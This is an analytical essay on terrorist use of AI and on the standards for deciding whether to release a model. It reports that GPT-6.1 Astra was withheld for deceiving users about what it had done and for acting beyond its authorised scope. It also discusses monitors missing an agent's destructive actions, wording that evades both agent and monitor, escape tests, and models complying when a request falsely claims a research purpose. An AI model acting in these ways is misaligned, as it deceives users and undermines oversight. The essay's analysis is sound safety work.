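New evidence from Nigeria challenges the idea that terrorists are slow to adopt AI. Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher, interviewed former members of Boko Haram and its rival, Islamic State West Africa Province. They described using AI to plan attacks, fix weapons and design explosives. She told AFP that the groups had dedicated AI units and organised training, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* quotes her view that people have significantly underestimated terrorists' use of AI.

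Ingram, a former US counterterrorism official, points out that the study consists of 57 interviews with 27 people, with no computer logs to confirm what they said and no proof that the fighters became more lethal. In one account, a chatbot gave advice on getting past a military base's defences, but mechanics and fighters still had to prepare and practise before the group took the base. The advice may well have helped, but the group already had vehicles, mechanics and experienced fighters, which makes its situation very different from that of an unskilled person acting alone.

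### What a usable answer measures

Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, announced the first benchmark designed specifically to test whether models help terrorists in *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026). It tested 27 models with almost 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist uses of AI. About a third of the answers gave usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. The models fully refused 57% of the time, and in another 15% of cases they began with a refusal but then provided the material.

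Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, says his team graded nearly 2,500 answers, so each model answered only about 90 prompts on average. Of the 27 models, 23 were open, including two that had been altered to stop them refusing requests. Those two complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model received the same number of prompts and every compliant answer from those two counted as usable, leaving them out would lower the overall rate of usable answers from about 33% to about 28%.

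An average over models also doesn't show what an offender could get, because an offender can choose the most helpful model. Offenders can lie about their purpose too, which takes no technical skill. When prompts with the same technical content gave research as the purpose instead of an openly harmful one, compliance rose from 17% to 42%.

Hadley calls the results a lower bound because each model answered each prompt only once, while a real user can rephrase a question or ask again. Angell and colleagues' results with repeated sampling make this plausible. The benchmark also covered only 26 of about 150 types of misuse. But the bound applies to what a persistent user could get a model to write, and it is weak evidence of how many attacks would succeed.

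The benchmark compares an answer with what a competent person could find online in a similar amount of time. It measures whether the answer gives someone better information, but doesn't measure whether they are more likely to succeed in an attack. Someone who receives a usable answer still has to understand it, get what they need, do the practical work without being caught and go through with the attack.

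Suppose 1,000 people who want to commit an attack get usable answers from a model, but only 50 are able and willing to act on them. If 40 of those 50 would have found another way without the model, the model is responsible for ten attacks. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Even ten attacks would be very serious, but a benchmark can't show whether a model would cause ten, 500 or none.

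The test may also miss help that builds up over a long conversation. Hadley argues that people who picture one decisive answer overlook conversations in which a model corrects small mistakes, removes doubts and responds as if the plan were serious. Together, such minor answers could make someone more likely to go through with an attack, even if a grader would not count any of them as usable.

He also argues that if terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, simple and adaptable, as the sceptics say, an open model without safeguards should appeal to them, particularly since no company can see how they use it. This is a good reason to expect terrorists to use such models, but a weaker reason to expect new kinds of attack, because a model's ease of use doesn't make difficult weapons easy to build.

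### Conventional attacks

Most terrorists use simple weapons. CSIS reports that guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. In Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious*, Ryan Brobst argues that AI companies focus too much on the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, when the most likely danger is that AI will make ordinary attacks more effective.

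His main evidence is how much the death toll varies between similar attacks. He counts five deaths from the Boston Marathon bombing and 168 from the Oklahoma City bombing, and attributes the difference largely to knowledge, planning and logistics. AI could help with all three. But the Oklahoma City bombers had also learned from military training, which a chatbot may not be able to replace.

Expertise with an exotic weapon doesn't guarantee a high death toll. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, were the work of a US government researcher who specialised in biological weapons. In 2016, a gunman with no training from a terrorist group killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando.

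Exotic attacks are rare, but they may still deserve as much attention as conventional ones. Suppose conventional terrorism kills 5,000 people a year and AI raises that by 10%, or 500 deaths. A biological attack that killed a million people would add the same expected number of deaths if AI raised its yearly probability by one in 2,000. Nobody can measure a change that small from past attacks. The case for working on conventional attacks is stronger on practical grounds, because there are real cases to learn from and models' safeguards are uneven. Tech Against Terrorism found that models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third in some other weapons categories.

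The known cases are hard to interpret. Breaking Defense mentions a January 2025 bombing in Las Vegas, which police described as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to help build an explosive device. SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* cites Finnish court records about a 16-year-old who used ChatGPT for nearly four months to research a stabbing before injuring three classmates. A stabbing takes little technical skill, so if ChatGPT made a difference there, perhaps it helped the teenager keep planning.

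Tech Against Terrorism has counted more than 30 public cases of AI acting as an operational assistant in terrorism or mass violence. These cases are linked to more than 70 deaths, though some or all of those deaths might have happened without AI.

### Who is missing from the record

Companies can report only the misuse they detect on their own systems. Anthropic can see how people use Claude, but no one monitors the open models people run on their own computers. Anthropic also says its 2026 report describes its most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones.

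Detection and selective publication can distort the record in opposite directions. Suppose 100 skilled and 100 unskilled offenders use a model, and the company catches 20 of the skilled and 60 of the unskilled, who make more mistakes. Its list of banned accounts would make unskilled offenders look three times as common as skilled ones. If it published only the ten most impressive cases, readers might conclude that nearly all offenders are experts.

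Police records also overrepresent failures, at least for cybercrime. A hacker who follows a model's bad advice may end up in court, while one who succeeds may never be identified, so models can look less useful to criminals than they are. The bias is probably weaker for terrorism, because the police usually identify someone who carries out a shooting and can search their devices. Records in both fields almost entirely omit people who gave up after a model refused to help, which hides some of the benefit of safeguards. Hadley adds that prosecutions reflect what people did months or years earlier, often with older models.

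The hardest question is what would have happened without the model. If 40% of adults use chatbots, presumably about 40% of attackers will have used one too, even if it didn't help them. The number of attacks with some link to AI will therefore rise as chatbots become more popular, just as the number of attackers who had used a search engine rose when search engines spread.

Investigators could learn more by recording what each offender had tried before using a model and where those attempts failed. The ransomware seller's basic coding skills are evidence of this kind, but most published cases give much more detail about what the model did than about what the offender could already do.

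## What standard of safety to require before release

A developer has to decide whether to release a model before anyone can count the accidents and crimes that will involve it. The developer can apply at least four standards, and the same model can pass one and fail another.

| Standard | The developer releases the model if | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum failure rate | It fails less often than a fixed limit | Confirming a very low rate takes too many tests |
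| Parity with people | It does no more harm than people who do the same work | Few studies measure how often people fail badly |
| Acceptable expected loss | Its benefits outweigh its expected harm | A guess about the worst case can decide the answer |
| Capability thresholds | It lacks certain dangerous abilities, or has safeguards to match them | Someone still has to decide which safeguards are good enough |

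### One failure in a billion hours

The best-known limit on failure rates comes from aviation, and it is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* why this is less extreme than it sounds. If a critical system met the target exactly, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

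By the rule of three, showing that a system meets a target of one failure per billion hours would take about three billion test hours without a failure. Running day and night, one copy of the system would need over 340,000 years, and 10,000 copies would need 34 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses a target ten times stricter and finds that 10,000 copies would run for an average of 114 years before the first failure.

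Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after a system has run for $t_0$ hours without failing. The chance that it runs for another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After seeing 1,000 hours without a failure, an observer should expect a 1% chance of failure during the next ten-hour flight. To have even odds of a billion more hours without a failure, the observer would need to have already seen a billion failure-free hours.

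Finding and fixing bugs doesn't avoid the problem, because the common bugs appear first and the rest take longer and longer to find. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from one program's first six bugs and calculated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. A fix can also introduce a new bug, which would take another long test to find.

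Both papers conclude that testing alone can't establish such a low failure rate for complex software. Aviation authorities had in effect already accepted this. The guidelines for certifying aircraft software set no numerical failure rate, on the grounds that no available method could give a trustworthy figure, and concentrate on good practice and documentation. *Design for validation* reports that Britain's aviation authority certified the Airbus A320 even though its head of avionics admitted that it couldn't fully verify the software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a later international standard for safety-related systems, still acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability through testing. Aviation therefore isn't a precedent for requiring AI developers to prove a one-in-a-billion failure rate, since it doesn't prove one for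 its own software.

### What engineers add to testing

One addition is redundancy. Suppose three teams each write a version of the same program, and the versions vote on every output. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail together is about

$$3p^2 = 3 \times (10^{-6})^2 = 3 \times 10^{-12}$$

Butler and Finelli calculate that, with one execution per second, this system would fail about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, its chance of failing in an hour could be as high as 1%.

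Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so programmers working separately still make mistakes on the same ones. Independence is also very hard to confirm by testing. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably show no shared failure. A tester who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

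Engineers also limit how much depends on any one component. Under guidelines for the British nuclear industry, according to Littlewood and Strigini, designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 failure-free tests could support a claim of that failure rate. Any further safety has to come from elsewhere, such as a separate and much simpler shutdown mechanism.

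Suppose a reactor needs an emergency shutdown once every ten years. If it relies only on software that fails once in 10,000 demands, a shutdown would fail about once in 100,000 years. Adding a mechanical system that fails once in 1,000 demands would reduce this to once in 100 million years if the two fail independently. Independent failure is more believable for a computer and a falling control rod than for two computer programs.

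Engineers collect their evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For an office agent, engineers might argue that the agent can't delete customer records because it doesn't have permission and nobody can grant that permission without a manager's approval. A reviewer could check the permissions and look for a way to bypass the manager's approval.

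A safety case is only as good as its evidence. Littlewood and Strigini warn that people often combine different kinds of evidence informally and unconvincingly. They argue that even rigorously combining evidence of a good development process with a long failure-free test would raise confidence only modestly.

### What carries over to language models

Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process each one quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the test that would take over a million years for flight software takes 16 days. Developers can also test language models faster by running many copies at once, so three billion short answers would be expensive but probably not impossible. It would be harder to choose inputs that resemble future use and to judge every answer correctly.

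Redundancy carries over less well from aviation to AI. Suppose an agent takes a destructive action in one task in 10,000, and a second model that monitors it misses 1% of destructive actions. If the monitor also misses 1% of this agent's destructive actions, one task in a million ends in an undetected destructive action. But if the monitor misses half of them because the two models had similar training, the rate is one in 20,000. An attacker can make the models fail together more often by searching for wording that gets past both and then sharing it, whereas natural faults in an aeroplane aren't chosen to defeat its backups.

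The most useful idea for agents is probably to limit what a component can do. An agent without permission to change a database can't delete it, however badly the agent reasons. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now believes frontier training should have no live internet access. It isolates the models behind several barriers and has teams of its strongest models try to escape. It also monitors the models, because the Hugging Face incident showed that isolation alone wasn't enough.

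Many limits on what an agent can do make it less useful. An agent can't manage someone's email, for example, without access to it. A chatbot is harder to limit in this way because its answers are the product, and no permission setting can block wrong drug doses while allowing correct ones.

Safety cases are harder to write for a general-purpose model than for a railway signal. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that engineers first decide what counts as part of the system and what conditions it will operate in, and that they usually consider only intended use. A general-purpose model has few fixed operating conditions, and some of its users will deliberately misuse it. Navaie adds that no finite set of tests can cover a system with practically unlimited inputs.

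Navaie still thinks structured evidence is worthwhile. He compares it to clinical trials, which can't cover every kind of patient but make claims about a drug much easier to check and dispute. This seems right, provided someone independent does the checking. None of the ten alignment papers in his pilot sample cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample is very small, but the result is discouraging for a method that depends on critical reviewers.

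A developer's record with earlier models is weaker evidence that the next one is safe than it may seem. If a method has worked $n$ times out of $n$ and we know nothing else about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it works next time at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten safe models, the next would still have a 1 in 12 chance of being unsafe. Even this estimate assumes that the new model resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

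### How developers decide now

Most large developers have policies based on capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) compares twelve companies' policies. All twelve describe safeguards for deployment, nine set capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting deployment and eight have conditions for halting development. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, in February 2026, and according to Semafor will no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards if it doesn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

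OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a typical example. If a model reaches the "High" threshold in an area such as cybersecurity or biology, OpenAI won't deploy it until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. In biology, the threshold covers models that could meaningfully help novices cause harm. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

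Thresholds avoid the problem that the 1993 methods couldn't solve, because it is much easier to test whether a model can do something than to show that it fails less than once in a billion uses. They also work well for misuse, since a model that succeeds at an attack only half the time may still be dangerous. But "sufficiently minimized" doesn't set a numerical limit, so once a model crosses a threshold, the company still needs one of the other three standards to decide whether its safeguards are good enough.

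The law leaves much of this to the companies. California requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk, and the EU's code of practice asks for measurable tiers of risk. OpenAI has published a framework that explains how its practices fit both the California law and the EU code (OpenAI, 2026). In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said that progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that risks now emerge during development. AISI wants to help establish best practice that could later become formal standards, but it isn't trying to impose requirements.

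OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release.

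Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, thinks this approach could make things worse. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on ad hoc judgement while under great pressure to let progress continue, so companies might carry on as before, but with the reviewers' approval. He adds that blocking a dangerous deployment doesn't address other risks, such as the theft of a company's research.

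His objection is most convincing against a claim such as "this model has no harmful aims", which nobody can yet verify, and less convincing against "this agent can't reach the internet", which engineers can test by attacking the containment and repairing the weaknesses they find. A safety case made mostly of claims about containment could be useful now, even if some of those claims turn out to be wrong.

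### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two areas. It was more deceptive, and wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also stayed within its authorised scope less reliably. It continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

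Jain's explanation amounts to a kind of parity standard that compares a new model with the previous model instead of a person. This is practical because a developer can give both models the same tests and doesn't need to know either one's true failure rate in use. The standard stops models from getting worse, but it doesn't establish that the previous model was safe enough.

The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will give up a release over failures it finds in testing. It is weaker evidence about rare failures, because the failures in this case were common enough to show up in tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that had failed earlier in the year, during limited internal use, in ways that the existing pre-deployment tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added monitoring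 of whole tasks before it restored limited access.

OpenAI has probably not wasted most of its work on GPT-6.1 Astra, because it hopes to train future models from the same base and has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. If it adopts common tests, outsiders may more easily tell whether a company has applied its own standard consistently.

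### What waiting costs

Caution slows developers' work. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the stricter security rules caused significant costs and delays to research, and that the expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covers.

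More importantly, a very strict standard keeps the model from people who would have benefited from it. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about robotic surgery in their paper on the limits of testing. Human surgeons fail fairly often, so a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk to patients. A regulator who demanded proof that the robot fails no more than once in a billion hours would prevent its use and leave patients at greater risk.

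Suppose an AI tool that helps dispatchers prioritise emergency calls would prevent 100 deaths a year and cause ten, saving 90 lives a year overall. If the developer instead spends five years removing every fatal error, 450 more people die in the meantime. The perfect version would save only ten more lives a year than the flawed one, so it would take 45 years to make up for the delay. Releasing the flawed version now and continuing to improve it would be better still.

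Here, requiring proof about the worst case does more harm than good. The ten deaths are terrible, and they will get more attention than the 100 people who survived, because the victims' families can blame a machine. But a standard that counts the harm a system causes but not the harm it prevents will reject many systems that save lives.

The answer can change if the tool could also cause a much larger disaster. If the worst failure would kill $D$ people and has a yearly probability $p$, using the tool still saves lives on average as long as $pD$ is less than 90.

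| Deaths in the worst failure | Highest yearly chance at which the tool still saves lives on average |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 111 |
| 1 million | about 1 in 11,000 |
| 8 billion | about 1 in 89 million |

The tool easily passes if its worst failure would kill 100 people. If it could kill a million, showing from experience alone that the risk was low enough would take about 33,000 years without a disaster. The tool would still save 90 lives a year, but whether that justified releasing it would depend on a probability that nobody can measure.

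If there is no limit to how bad a failure can be, the expected loss may be infinite. Suppose a disaster ten times as deadly is always 100 times rarer. Each step up in severity then adds a tenth as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the total stays small. But if a disaster ten times as deadly is only half as likely, each step adds five times as much as the one before, and the total keeps growing until the disasters are large enough to kill everyone. Without that limit, no number of lives saved in ordinary use could outweigh the expected loss.

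This argument could be used against almost any decision, including a decision to wait, because someone can imagine an extremely unlikely way for it to end in catastrophe. For example, a delayed model might have helped to stop a pandemic. The argument should therefore count only when there is a plausible way for the disaster to happen. A tool that only advises dispatchers has no obvious way to cause a million deaths, because dispatchers can overrule it and the health service can switch it off. An agent that can break into computer networks and copy itself could much more plausibly cause that many.

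Limiting a system's access can make an earlier release reasonable. If the design keeps the worst failure small and reversible, a developer can compare expected benefits with expected harms and learn more through a gradual release. Capability thresholds help identify models whose worst failures could be large or irreversible. For those models, a good average record is not enough, and the developer should have to show outside reviewers what would stop the worst failures.

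The harm from delaying a release also depends on what people can use in the meantime. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, its customers still had GPT-6 Astra. If an existing tool saves 90 lives a year and a new one would save 95, delaying the new one means five more deaths a year. If the new tool's worst failure could kill a million people, it would then be worth releasing only if it raised the yearly chance of that failure by less than one in 200,000.
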